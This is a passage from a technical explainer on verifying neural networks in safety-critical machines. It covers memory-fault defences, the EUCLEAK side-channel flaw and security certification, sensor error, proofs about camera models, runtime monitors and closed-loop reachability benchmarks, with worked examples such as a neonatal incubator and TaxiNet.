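| Error-correcting memory | One flipped bit per word, which it corrects, and two, which it reports | Larger groups of flips, and faults in the processor |
| Checksums during operation | Changed weights and many calculation errors | Faults in the checksum or in the comparison |
| Redundant computation | Any fault that affects only one of the copies | Faults that all copies share |
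| Range limits | Values far outside the normal range | Wrong values inside the range |

The usual error-correcting code, SECDED, adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. It restores the exact weight, so the proof about the network applies again. Many cheap chips lack it, including much of the memory in small satellites, according to Ma and Bloom. They simulated particle strikes on six networks that predict a number, with a third of the strikes flipping several neighbouring bits. They then measured how much longer each defence let the device wait before reloading clean weights. SECDED made this interval 1.62 times as long if the device could tolerate a 5% larger prediction error, but only 1.07 times as long if it could tolerate 50%, because by then many words contained more flips than the code can correct.

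Ma and Bloom's own method achieved 2.04 and 1.96 without extra memory hardware. They train the network so that each row of weights roughly follows a smooth pattern, and the software replaces a weight that breaks the pattern with an estimate based on the other weights. Because the estimate is only close to the original weight, a property proved for the original network may be false for the repaired one, especially if it held by a small margin.

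A checksum can test the calculation as well as the stored data. For example, suppose a layer has two units with weights (2, −3) and (1, 4). Before deployment, the maker adds the two rows of weights and stores the result, (3, 1). For the input (2, 1), the weighted sums are 1 and 6, which add up to 7, and the stored row also gives 3·2 + 1·1 = 7. If a flipped top bit turns −3 into 125, the weighted sums become 129 and 6, and their total of 135 no longer matches. With floating-point arithmetic, the comparison needs a tolerance, so small errors can go undetected.

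Redundant computation needs more resources than any other defence. Three copies of a circuit that vote on each result take more than three times the area and power of one. A microcontroller can run the network twice instead, but if both runs read the same damaged weight, they produce the same wrong answer. *NAPER* (2025) describes a scheme with several models that can recover from any number of bit flips as long as the flips hit only one model in each layer. The scheme protects the stored parameters but not the program, the circuits or temporary results.

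Range limits need the least effort. Hong and colleagues replaced the ReLU in one image classifier with a version that never exceeds 6, and the share of vulnerable parameters fell from 47% to 3%. Ma and Bloom warn that such limits suit classifiers better than networks whose output is a quantity, such as heater power. For the incubator, a limit on the final output would be more useful. A few lines of code could cap the heater at 10% whenever the skin reading is at least 38 °C, even if the weights were corrupted. A fault could still make the chip skip those lines, so the maker might put the cap in a separate circuit.

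### EUCLEAK

A security module can also lose its key without any fault. The most instructive recent case is the flaw that Roche (2024) described in *EUCLEAK*. It was in the cryptographic library of Infineon, one of the largest makers of secure elements, and concerned ECDSA, a common signature method. An ECDSA signature contains the number

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n,

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, k is a random number for this signature only, r is a published number that depends on k, and n is a fixed public number. Anyone who learns k for one signature can solve the equation for d.

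Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, in which the number of divisions depends on k. Modulo 7, for example, it takes two divisions to invert 3 (7 = 2·3 + 1 and 3 = 3·1) but three to invert 5 (7 = 1·5 + 2, 5 = 2·2 + 1 and 2 = 2·1). The differences were visible in the chip's electromagnetic emissions, and Roche used them to attack a YubiKey 5Ci, a login token.

The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level of the Common Criteria scheme, according to NinjaLab, Roche's company. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists YubiKey 5 tokens with firmware before version 5.7 and the YubiHSM 2 before version 2.4.0 as affected. The YubiHSM 2 is one of the two commercial modules that Athalye and colleagues compared with their own module for speed. NinjaLab found the same weakness in two of Infineon's newer products, the Optiga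 Trust M and the Optiga TPM. Roche believed that every Infineon security chip with this library was vulnerable, but he had not tested the attack on passports, cryptocurrency wallets or cars.

An attacker needs physical access to the device and specialised equipment, which cost about €11,000 according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. To misuse a login token, the attacker may also need the owner's user name and password or PIN. heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* gives the official severity as medium, 4.9 out of 10. According to SC Media, Roche reported the flaw in April 2024, and Infineon had a tested patch by late July.

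In 2021 NinjaLab had already used a similar attack to extract a key from Google's Titan security token, which contained an older NXP chip. Even after Infineon patched EUCLEAK, the security company NCC Group worked on reproducing the attack at a client's request, as Kondziela (2025) reports in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*.

If an incubator used a vulnerable module, an attacker with the module on a workbench could copy its key and forge its attestation reports. Giving each incubator a different key would limit the damage from each attack to one device.

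### What the evaluations examine

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating product security. The maker writes a security target, a document that defines which parts of the product the laboratory will examine and which threats they must withstand. A certificate can therefore leave out a component the buyer cares about. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, describes how thorough the examination is. A separate rating, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, describes how strong an attacker the product must resist. Roche places secure elements like Infineon's at AVA_VAN.5, the highest rating.

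Under the international agreement described in Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, other countries treat a certificate at assurance level EAL3 or above as EAL2, unless the product follows requirements that the member countries developed together.

FIPS 140-3, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. Laboratories check whether a module meets them, for instance whether it uses approved algorithms and tests itself at startup. BSI, the British standards body, certifies modules against the same international standard, and its reviewers confirm which modules and security levels the test report covers. This kind of conformance test is narrower than asking experts to break a chip in any way they can.

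Full Common Criteria evaluations are expensive for a cheap connected device, so the industry has created lighter schemes. SESIP is an evaluation method for the chips and basic software in such devices. PSA Certified covers the root of trust in a chip. It has three main levels and uses SESIP profiles for some of its evaluations.

| PSA Certified level | What it involves | Attacks it covers |
|---|---|---|
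| 1 | A check that the maker applied good security principles | None tested in a laboratory |
| 2 | 25 days of evaluation | Software attacks |
| 3 | 35 days, with access to the design | Software attacks, physical attacks and side channels |

The 35 days include reviewing the documents and writing the report, so the laboratory spends only part of that time on attacks. Evaluators score each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and other resources it requires, and Level 3 covers only attacks that score below 21. A correctly certified chip can therefore still be vulnerable to an attack that scores 21 or more. A separate document, most recently GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), lists the attack methods to consider.

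Security certificates apply to particular versions of a product. When a maker changes a product with a Common Criteria certificate, it has to describe the change and its effects on security. The certification body may extend the certificate after a minor change, but a major one requires a new evaluation. FIPS 140-3 modules also need a new review after relevant changes. A security patch can therefore leave users to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that isn't certified yet. A hospital that insists on certified versions could run the vulnerable one for longer.

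### Proofs and certificates find different flaws

A security evaluation tests the real chip, with all its physical effects, but only against the attacks that the laboratory tries, which is why evaluations missed EUCLEAK. A proof covers every input, though only for the effects that its model includes. Parfait requires a module's timing to be independent of its secrets, so an inversion with a variable number of steps would probably have failed verification even if nobody had thought of this attack.

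Conversely, a module may take the same number of cycles for every key but draw slightly more power when it processes a 1 than when it processes a 0. The module would pass verification with Parfait, because Parfait's model doesn't include power consumption, but an evaluator with a probe might extract the key within a few hours.

Neither a proof about the HSM nor its certificate covers the incubator's weights, which sit in ordinary working memory outside the module.

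## From the physical scene to the numbers the network receives

An authentic reading can still be wrong, like the one from the probe that slipped onto the mattress. The network never receives the baby's temperature itself, only a number from a sensor. Write s for the physical state and e for everything else that affects the reading, such as weather, wear and interference. The network's input is then

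x = S(s, e),

where S describes the sensor. In the incubator, s includes the baby's skin temperature, and e includes the position of the probe, its age and any electrical noise on the cable.

### What the proof leaves open

Suppose engineers have correctly proved that the output meets a condition for every input in X. The device can then violate the condition only if the input lies outside X or if the device does not compute the proved network. Therefore

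P(violation) ≤ P(x outside X) + P(device does not compute the proved network).

The right-hand side is an upper limit, because an input outside X often does no harm. If one reading in 10,000 lies outside X and the device computes something other than the verified network once in a million readings, the limit is about 1 in 9,900. Better security hardware would hardly lower this limit, because almost all of it comes from readings outside X.

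The two-input network from the earlier sections,

f = ReLU(0.85·x₁ + x₂) − 0.9·ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂),

is never negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Now suppose that the sensor for x₂ always reads 0.05 too low. When the true values are (1, 0), the network receives (1, −0.05) and outputs

(0.85 − 0.05) − 0.9·(0.9 + 0.05) = −0.055.

The proof still holds because −0.05 is outside the input set. The same offset gives a worse output, −0.093, when x₁ is about 0.06. The earlier shortcut of checking only the lowest corner fails once x₂ can be negative.

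If the device stores x₂ as an unsigned integer, −0.05 saturates at 0 and the output at x₁ = 1 is 0.04 again. But the sensor error still affects other readings. When the true x₂ is 0.5, the network receives 0.45, which lies inside the input set. The output is not negative, but it is computed for the wrong value of x₂.

The inequality therefore limits violations of a condition on the readings. To limit violations of a condition on the physical state, engineers also need a limit on the sensor's error. If the incubator's probe is never wrong by more than 0.3 °C, they can prove that heater power stays at or below 10% for all readings from 37.7 to 42.3 °C. This covers every baby whose real skin temperature is between 38 and 42 °C. The slipped probe was wrong by 4.8 °C, so this proof would not have helped.

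### How sensors go wrong

A box around an input limits the size of an error, whatever caused it. The table shows which errors fit into a small box.

| Behaviour | Example | Does a small box cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | A probe always reads 0.2 °C low | Yes, if the box is wider than the offset |
| Drift | The offset grows a little every month | Only until it outgrows the box |
| Saturation | A probe reports 42 °C for everything above 42 °C | Not if the true value is far above the limit |
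| Missing samples | The cable fails and the software repeats the last reading | Not once the true value has moved on |
| Blur | Grease on a camera lens | Rarely, because pixels at edges change a lot |
| Reflections | Low sun on a wet runway | No, because whole areas turn white |
| Deception | Someone shines a laser into the sensor | Only if the attacker can make no more than small changes |

Engineers can handle some of these errors in the specification. If the probe saturates at 42 °C, a reading of exactly 42 means "42 or more", so the required heater power at that reading should also be safe for a baby at 43 °C. Missing samples are harder to handle because a repeated reading of 36.8 °C looks normal. The software has to report that no new reading has arrived.

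Cameras are the hardest case. Blur can lower a pixel at the edge of a white runway stripe from 0.9 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 102 brightness levels. The robustness proofs in the earlier stop-sign example covered changes of only up to 3 levels.

Deliberate deception can also produce large errors. Many self-driving vehicles find their position with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which false laser signals caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in three popular localisation algorithms. An analysis of the algorithms' weaknesses guided the attack, so the figure does not indicate the error to expect at an arbitrary location. According to *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), earlier attacks on LiDAR added nonexistent objects and hid or distorted real ones, and researchers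 have also deceived cameras with stickers and projected light.

Whether such an error causes an accident depends on the rest of the vehicle. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, describes several ways false LiDAR data can lead to a collision, many of which require the vehicle to rely on LiDAR more than on its other sensors. Message authentication does not detect such attacks, and past readings cannot be used to estimate P(x outside X) when an attacker chooses e.

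### Proofs about haze, light and movement

A verifier can cover a large physical change if engineers make the change itself an input. *DeepCert* (2021) models haze with the formula

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C,

where x is a pixel of the clear picture, C is the colour of the haze and ε is its density. With white haze (C = 1) and ε = 0.2, a dark pixel of 0.1 becomes 0.28, while a bright one of 0.9 becomes 0.92. A box that includes this picture has to let the dark pixel change by 46 levels. If every pixel may change that much independently, the box also contains countless pictures of random speckle, and the verifier will probably find one that the network gets wrong. The formula has only one unknown, ε, and is linear in it. Engineers can therefore put it in front of the network as an extra layer and verify all densities from 0 to 0.2.

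*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) uses such layers for hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. With these layers, the same verification methods proved robustness over ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as they could without them.

Rotation is harder than haze because a pixel's value can jump as an edge moves across it. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (2024) encloses each pixel's value between several straight lines, for rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts of a flat picture. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the method to a camera that moves in three dimensions. It works as follows:

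1. For each pixel and each camera angle, a formula gives the point in the original photograph from which the pixel takes its value.
2. The program calculates this value at a number of angles and fits straight lines above and below the results. Between those angles, the true value could still cross the lines.
3. The program calculates the fastest rate at which the pixel can change. If that is 0.5 per degree and the angles are 0.1° apart, the value can rise at most 0.025 above the average of its two neighbours. The program shifts the lines far enough to allow for this.
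4. A verifier checks the network for all pictures between the lines.

The formula holds for flat surfaces such as road signs and runways, as long as nothing blocks the view. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, the method certified 76% of pictures when the camera could turn sideways by up to 1°, 25% at 5° and none at 10°. Durand and colleagues also tested a network that shows a pilot whether the runway is visible. They certified only 16% of its test pictures for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°, although an aircraft on approach moves far more than that. Nobody had trained this network to be robust. The straight lines also enclose some pictures that no camera movement would produce, so the network may still be right about a picture that the method fails to certify.

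In an industrial example, *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studied a network with 92,481 parameters that detects new wildfires in infrared images taken from an aircraft. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its light over 5 by 5 pixels. The exact spread varies between sensors. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for the spread, which it had checked in the laboratory, but verifiers could not process the formula. The researchers therefore trained a small network to approximate it and put that network in front of the detector. The combined network has four inputs: two for the fire's position within the pixel, one for the blur and one for the fire's intensity.

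The detector had to report the fire for every combination of the four inputs. With up to four hours per background picture, α,β-CROWN proved this for 548 pictures, found counterexamples for 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. (Elsewhere the paper gives the total as 1,698 instead of 2,011.) A simpler property, with intensity as the only input, requires that a fire up to twice as strong never gets a lower score than the original. Checking it took about four minutes per picture, and it failed for 877 of the 2,011 pictures. A lower score can still be high enough to raise the alarm, so these are not all missed fires.

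The network that imitates the blur is unverified. Its errors on test data were smaller than the sensor's noise, but Refaeli and colleagues leave a proof for future work.

### A model of the whole camera

The proofs about camera movement and wildfires each start from a recorded picture. To cover every position of an aircraft, engineers need a model of S that calculates the picture from the position. For simple scenes, they can derive this model from optics. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) uses the geometry of a perspective camera to relate an aircraft's position to the input of a landing network, so that a verifier can treat the camera model and the landing network as one larger network.

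*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) builds a similar model for flat objects of known shape and uses it to train a network that estimates the camera's position. For a road sign between 0.35 and 1.5 metres away, the paper certifies that the estimate is never wrong by more than 43 cm or 22°. That limit is loose at such a short distance, though the median error was only 6 cm. Conventional methods had median errors as low as 4 mm when they produced an estimate, but most produced none for 14% to 30% of the positions and were sometimes wrong by more than 60°. The certificate requires the whole sign to be in view and limits how many pixels may differ from the ideal picture.

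A runway with skid marks, worn paint and grass at the edges has no such formula. The best-known attempt to model one is the TaxiNet study by Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. TaxiNet steers a taxiing aircraft with a camera on the right wing. From each picture it estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a fixed rule sets the steering angle:

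φ = −0.74·p − 0.44·θ.

The researchers proceeded in five steps.

1. They took 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and up to 30° off course, along 200 metres of runway. TaxiNet works on pictures of 8 by 16 grey pixels. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the originals were colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, so 216,000 numbers became 128.
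2. They trained a generator, a network that produces a picture from p, θ and two extra numbers. The extra numbers stand for other variations, such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view. During training, a second network tried to tell the generator's pictures from the simulator's, and the generator improved until this became difficult.
3. Verifiers could not handle this generator, so the researchers trained a smaller one with ReLU layers to imitate it.
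4. They connected the small generator to TaxiNet, which gave a network with four inputs instead of 128. They divided all positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell.
5. From these angles and the aircraft's equations of motion, they calculated which cells the aircraft could enter next. The next section explains how such calculations follow a machine over time.

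They proved that an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second stays on the runway from any position on it, provided the initial heading error is reasonably small. If the aircraft starts within 10 metres of the centre line and within 10° of the right heading, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce. To find out which pictures this leaves out, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to search for the generated picture closest to each training picture. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge. This is encouraging, but the matches are not exact, so strictly the proof does not cover even the training pictures. Those pictures also come from a simulator, and the researchers left other weather and times of day for later work.

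### Replies to the objection that the camera model is unproved

Critics can object that such a proof depends on the generator producing every possible picture of the runway, which nobody can prove.

One response is to build better generators. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, agree that generators like the one for TaxiNet reproduce complex scenes poorly. Their model, whose inputs have a physical meaning, reproduced pictures outside its training data more faithfully than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. They used it to reach a verdict on over 80% of the possible states in a colour benchmark for which nobody had published a verification result. This reduces the gap between the model and the camera but does not bound it.

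Another approach is to leave pictures out of the analysis. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera and TaxiNet with a table of measured error rates, such as how often the network answers "right" when the aircraft is left of the centre line. A program then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway. This method doesn't require a model of how pictures arise, but it treats errors in successive pictures as independent. They may not be, because a skid mark that looks like a centre line could mislead the network in twenty pictures in a row.

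*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) estimates how likely the camera model is to be wrong. The method first tests statistically whether the model covers the real system's behaviour, then calculates a lower limit on the probability of safe operation, and finally checks the model against data from the place where the system will work. In the experiments, this last check distinguished familiar surroundings from changed ones. This seems the most honest of the approaches, because it treats the camera model as a hypothesis that new data can refute. But the result is a probability, and its quality depends on the data.

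### Limits from data

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a limit for the next one. Suppose the incubator's maker compares the probe with an accurate thermometer 999 times and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. If the next error is added to the list, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, so it has at least a 99% probability of being no larger than the 990th recorded error. If that recorded error is 0.3 °C, the engineers can use 0.3 °C as the margin in their proof and add 1% to the right-hand side of the inequality.

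The argument assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed except that they are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 errors is equally likely. Drift breaks this assumption because later errors tend to be larger. Measuring the errors in a laboratory and then using the probe on a ward breaks it too. The 99% is an average over all babies, so the limit is still correct even if 1% of them are very premature and the probe always fails on their thin skin. Santa Cruz and colleagues object that such guarantees do not combine well when engineers assemble a system from several parts.

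A simpler rule applies when engineers only count failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each trial fails with a small probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, engineers can state with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For 10,000 pictures, the limit is 0.03%. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 90,000 an hour, so this limit still allows an average of 27 wrong answers an hour.

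In aviation, the usual target for catastrophic failures is at most one in 10⁹ flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one device or 34 years for 10,000 devices running day and night. Any relevant change to the device or its surroundings would restart the count. Simulators can run faster, but the resulting failure-rate limit applies to the simulator. Conformal prediction also needs about a billion recorded errors to set an error limit that is exceeded at most once in 10⁹ readings.

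Engineers reach such targets by combining parts whose failure rates they can measure. Testing a probe for 100,000 hours without a failure shows that it fails at most about 3 times in 100,000 hours, and a hundred incubators can supply those hours in six weeks. If two such probes fail independently, both fail in the same hour less than once in 10⁹ hours. But the failures may not be independent. A nurse may tape both probes to the same loose dressing, and two cameras pointed at the same wet runway record the same reflection.

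### Checks while the device runs

A device can check its inputs and reject those that the proof does not cover. The first term of the inequality then shrinks to the probability that x lies outside X and the check fails to detect it.

For a few sensor readings, the check takes a few lines of code. A range check would reject the −0.05 in the two-input example, but it would accept 0.45 in place of 0.5. It would also accept the slipped probe's 34.1 °C, which is possible for a cold baby. A limit on the rate of change would catch the slipped probe, because no baby cools by 4.8 °C in a minute.

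Cameras need more complicated checks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. These are an approach within 3 nautical miles of the runway and within certain angles. The second looks for unusual brightness, saturation, variety or number of edges in the picture. The third compares values inside the network with those from correctly recognised training pictures.

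On 2,212 computer-generated pictures, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time. The researchers give their results as shares of all pictures. Converted into error rates for each check, they look like this:

| Check | Wrong answers it missed | Correct answers it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 77% | 20% |
| Picture statistics | 80% | 19% |
| Values inside the network | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | 52% | 39% |

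The checks partly complement each other. Together they caught 48% of the wrong answers, about twice as many as the best single check, but they also rejected 39% of the correct ones. The 39% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because some of those pictures were outside the design domain and should be rejected even if the network found the runway. Dario and colleagues still conclude that the checks reject too much for a safety-critical system. They also could not check every condition of their design domain, which requires clear daylight, because the data contained no weather information.

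With a little random noise, the check based on picture statistics caught every wrong answer, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all pictures. With moderate frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of pictures, and the check missed 85% of those errors.

An alarm threshold that works on test data can also fail in use. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that predict when a robot is about to fail at its task, rather than monitors that check inputs. One monitor's threshold was chosen to give 5% false alarms but gave 26.5% in use. Choosing a threshold from past data assumes, much as conformal prediction does, that future data will resemble the past.

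False alarms also add up over repeated checks. At 25 pictures a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per picture means 900 false alarms an hour. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) avoids this by accumulating evidence over a whole run and limiting the probability that the run ever produces a false alarm. Its monitors test whether a system still behaves as its probabilistic model predicts. In all 148 test cases where the model was right, the measured false-alarm rate stayed below the chosen limit. Such a monitor could warn engineers that a camera model no longer fits the camera, but it needs enough pictures to do so, and the aircraft may already have acted on them by then.

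## Verifying the network together with the machine it controls

A network that controls a machine affects its own later inputs. If an error makes an aircraft turn, for example, its camera takes the next picture from a different place. A proof about a single run of the network does not show whether a small error will fade after a few steps or grow until the machine causes harm.

Suppose engineers have proved that the network in an insulin pump never outputs a dose above 0.5 units. If the pump can dose every five minutes, it can still deliver 6 units in an hour. Insulin works for several hours, so the effects of those twelve doses overlap and may be dangerous even if each dose would be harmless alone.

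### The closed loop

The network, the machine and the sensors form a closed loop. In the notation of the previous section, the physical state s gives the network the input x = S(s, e). The network outputs u = f(x), and the machine moves to the next state

s′ = F(s, u),

where F describes what the machine does during one control period, the time between two outputs.

Take a hospital cart that drives towards a wall. Its state is the distance d in metres. Once a second, the network reads d and sets the speed, in metres per second, to

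v = ReLU(0.5·d − 1).

If the cart changes speed instantly, the next distance is d − v. From 10 metres it drives to 6, then 4, then 3, and it keeps getting closer to 2 metres without passing it.

An ordinary verifier can prove that this network never raises the cart's speed as the wall gets nearer and that it sets the speed to zero at 2 metres or less. Both properties still hold if the software reads the sensor only every three seconds, but the cart then crashes. At 10 metres from the wall, the network sets a speed of 4 metres per second, so the cart would travel 12 metres before the next reading.

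### Following all states at once

Reachability analysis calculates a set that contains every state the closed loop can get into from a given set of starting states.

1. The tool begins with the start set, here all distances from 10 to 12 metres.
2. It encloses all outputs that the network can give for these states, using bounds like those in the earlier sections.
3. It encloses all states that the machine can reach during the next control period.
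4. If one of these states is unsafe, it stops without a proof. Otherwise it takes the states at the end of the period as the new start set and repeats the calculation.

The table shows the result for the cart with plain interval arithmetic, first for the whole start set and then for its two halves, 10 to 11 and 11 to 12 metres.

| Time | True distances (m) | Calculated in one piece | Calculated in two halves |
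|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| 1 s | 6 to 7 | 5 to 8 | 5.5 to 7.5 |
| 2 s | 4 to 4.5 | 2 to 6.5 | 3 to 5.5 |
| 3 s | 3 to 3.25 | −0.25 to 6.5 | 1.375 to 4.875 |
| 4 s | 2.5 to 2.625 | – | 0 to 4.875 |

In the first second, the speed is between 4 and 5 metres per second. The calculation gets its lower bound of 5 metres for the remaining distance by combining the shortest starting distance, 10 metres, with the highest speed, 5 metres per second, although the network chooses that speed only at 12 metres. The calculated range of distances becomes 1.5 times as wide every second, while the true range halves. After three seconds, the calculated range includes a collision that cannot happen.

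Splitting the start set delays the failure by one second. The error still grows by the same factor, so each further halving adds less than two seconds on average.

It is better to keep d as a variable in the calculation. As long as d is above 2, the next distance is then exactly d − (0.5·d − 1) = 0.5·d + 1. Real machines have nonlinear dynamics, so many tools use Taylor models, which combine a polynomial in the starting values with an interval for the remaining error.

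Engineers can also work backwards from a collision. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* for the collision-avoidance networks from the second section. They started with all states in which two aircraft at the same altitude are less than 500 feet apart. For each state, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and kept only the positions in which the network would have given the advice that led there. A chain of these steps that reaches back beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet, about 18.5 kilometres, is a complete path to a collision. To avoid analysing the network itself, they rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid and ran the network on every grid point they needed.

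The researchers assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys at once and an intruder who flies straight at constant speed. They still found collisions, including some with the original networks and no rounding. A more realistic model would contain the same collisions if it allowed these ideal conditions as a special case. The 186 competition problems about these networks concern single decisions, so a verifier could solve all of them without finding any of these collisions.

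### Twelve benchmarks in 2026

The ARCH workshop runs a yearly "friendly competition" for closed-loop tools but does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on twelve benchmarks. CORA represents sets with polynomial zonotopes, while CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the machine and zonotopes for the network. immrax uses intervals and polytopes, and assumes the network reacts continuously rather than at fixed times.

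The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. They have at most 12 inputs and 6 outputs, except in an aircraft advisory system that outputs nine scores. Many would fit on a microcontroller. The table gives the time for a successful proof on some of the benchmarks, with a dash where a tool has no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
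| Car keeps its distance when the car ahead brakes | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Quadrotor climbs to a set height and stays there | 33 s | 58 min | Not proved | – |
| Robot passes an obstacle, standard training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Robot passes an obstacle, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Not proved | 67 s | 14 min | – |
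| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | – | Not proved | – |

For ten of the twelve benchmarks, at least one tool proved or disproved every case for the full set of starting states, though one of these benchmarks used a simplified model of the pilot. Several cases were disproved. For example, three tools showed that a simple aircraft model can leave its safe range under its controller.

CROWN-Reach had to split the start set into 25 pieces for the robust robot controller and 640 for the other. The two controllers have the same size, so the difference comes from training. The developers trained the robust one on whole sets of inputs instead of single points. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's property only for a start set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the original volume.

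The spacecraft docking problem remained unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its speed limit, which rises in proportion to the distance from the other spacecraft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the limit is not linear in the position and velocity coordinates that the tools track. Balancing a pole on a cart was also difficult, because the controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the property covers 10 seconds, so errors can grow over 500 control steps. CORA proved the property for a smaller set of starting states, 40% as wide as the original in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of its volume.

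Small changes to the rest of the control loop changed the verification result. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller works when it acts 20 times a second, but immrax found a violation when the same network reacted continuously. In the aircraft benchmark, one starting descent rate was safe if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, but led to a near-collision if the pilot chose the worst.

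These four tools reached essentially the same verdicts as in 2025, on the same benchmarks and hardware. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach's time fell from 40 minutes to 14 for the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 for a cart on a spring.

### A verified car in a real hallway

These proofs are all about equations. *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) compared proofs with a physical machine, a one-tenth-scale racing car called the F1/10. The car drove at up to 2.4 metres per second through hallways with right-angled turns. A LiDAR sensor measured the distances to the walls, and the network set the steering angle ten times a second.

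Their model of the car has four state variables: two for position, one for speed v and one for heading θ. For a steering angle δ, the heading changes at the rate

v·tan(δ)/0.45,

where 0.45 metres is the distance between the axles. Another formula calculates each LiDAR reading from the geometry. If a wall is a metres away and a ray meets it at an angle α from the perpendicular, the reading is a/cos(α).

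That division makes the analysis difficult. For a wall 0.75 metres away, a ray at 80° is 4.32 metres long and a ray at 81° is 4.79, so an uncertainty of one degree in the heading can change the measured distance by almost half a metre. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both possibilities. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time.

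The full scan has 1,081 rays, far too many for the verifier, Verisig, so the researchers trained twelve networks that use 21 rays. Each has two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons. They trained half the networks with the reinforcement learning algorithm DDPG and half with a newer one, TD3. The property to verify was that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, from any starting point in a 20-centimetre-wide strip.

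Verisig proved this for seven of the twelve networks, after cutting the strip into pieces of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres. A typical piece took 1 to 2.5 hours. The tool finished 98 of 100 pieces for one network with 41 rays, and it proved nothing with 61 rays.

The researchers then ran the car with each network ten times in a hallway with the modelled dimensions and most reflective surfaces covered, and ten times with those surfaces uncovered. A run was safe if the car did not hit a wall. The table groups their results.

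| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| 2 verified, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 1 unverified, trained with TD3 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 4 unverified, trained with DDPG | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

When a ray hits a shiny surface at the wrong angle, it does not return, and the sensor reports that nothing is there. The geometric formula never produces such a reading, so the proofs did not cover it. Ivanov and colleagues traced the additional crashes to these missing rays. Some rays also failed in the covered hallway and caused crashes there. When the researchers deleted five rays near the corner in simulation, the tested TD3 networks again did better than the DDPG ones, and 75% and 83% of their runs were safe, compared with 24% and 51%.

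They conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in the covered hallway, but their figures support a weaker claim. Verified networks were safe in 91% of those runs and unverified ones in 90%, so verification did not identify the safer networks. This may be partly because Verisig can fail to verify a safe network. In the uncovered hallway, the training algorithm affected safety far more than whether the network had been verified.

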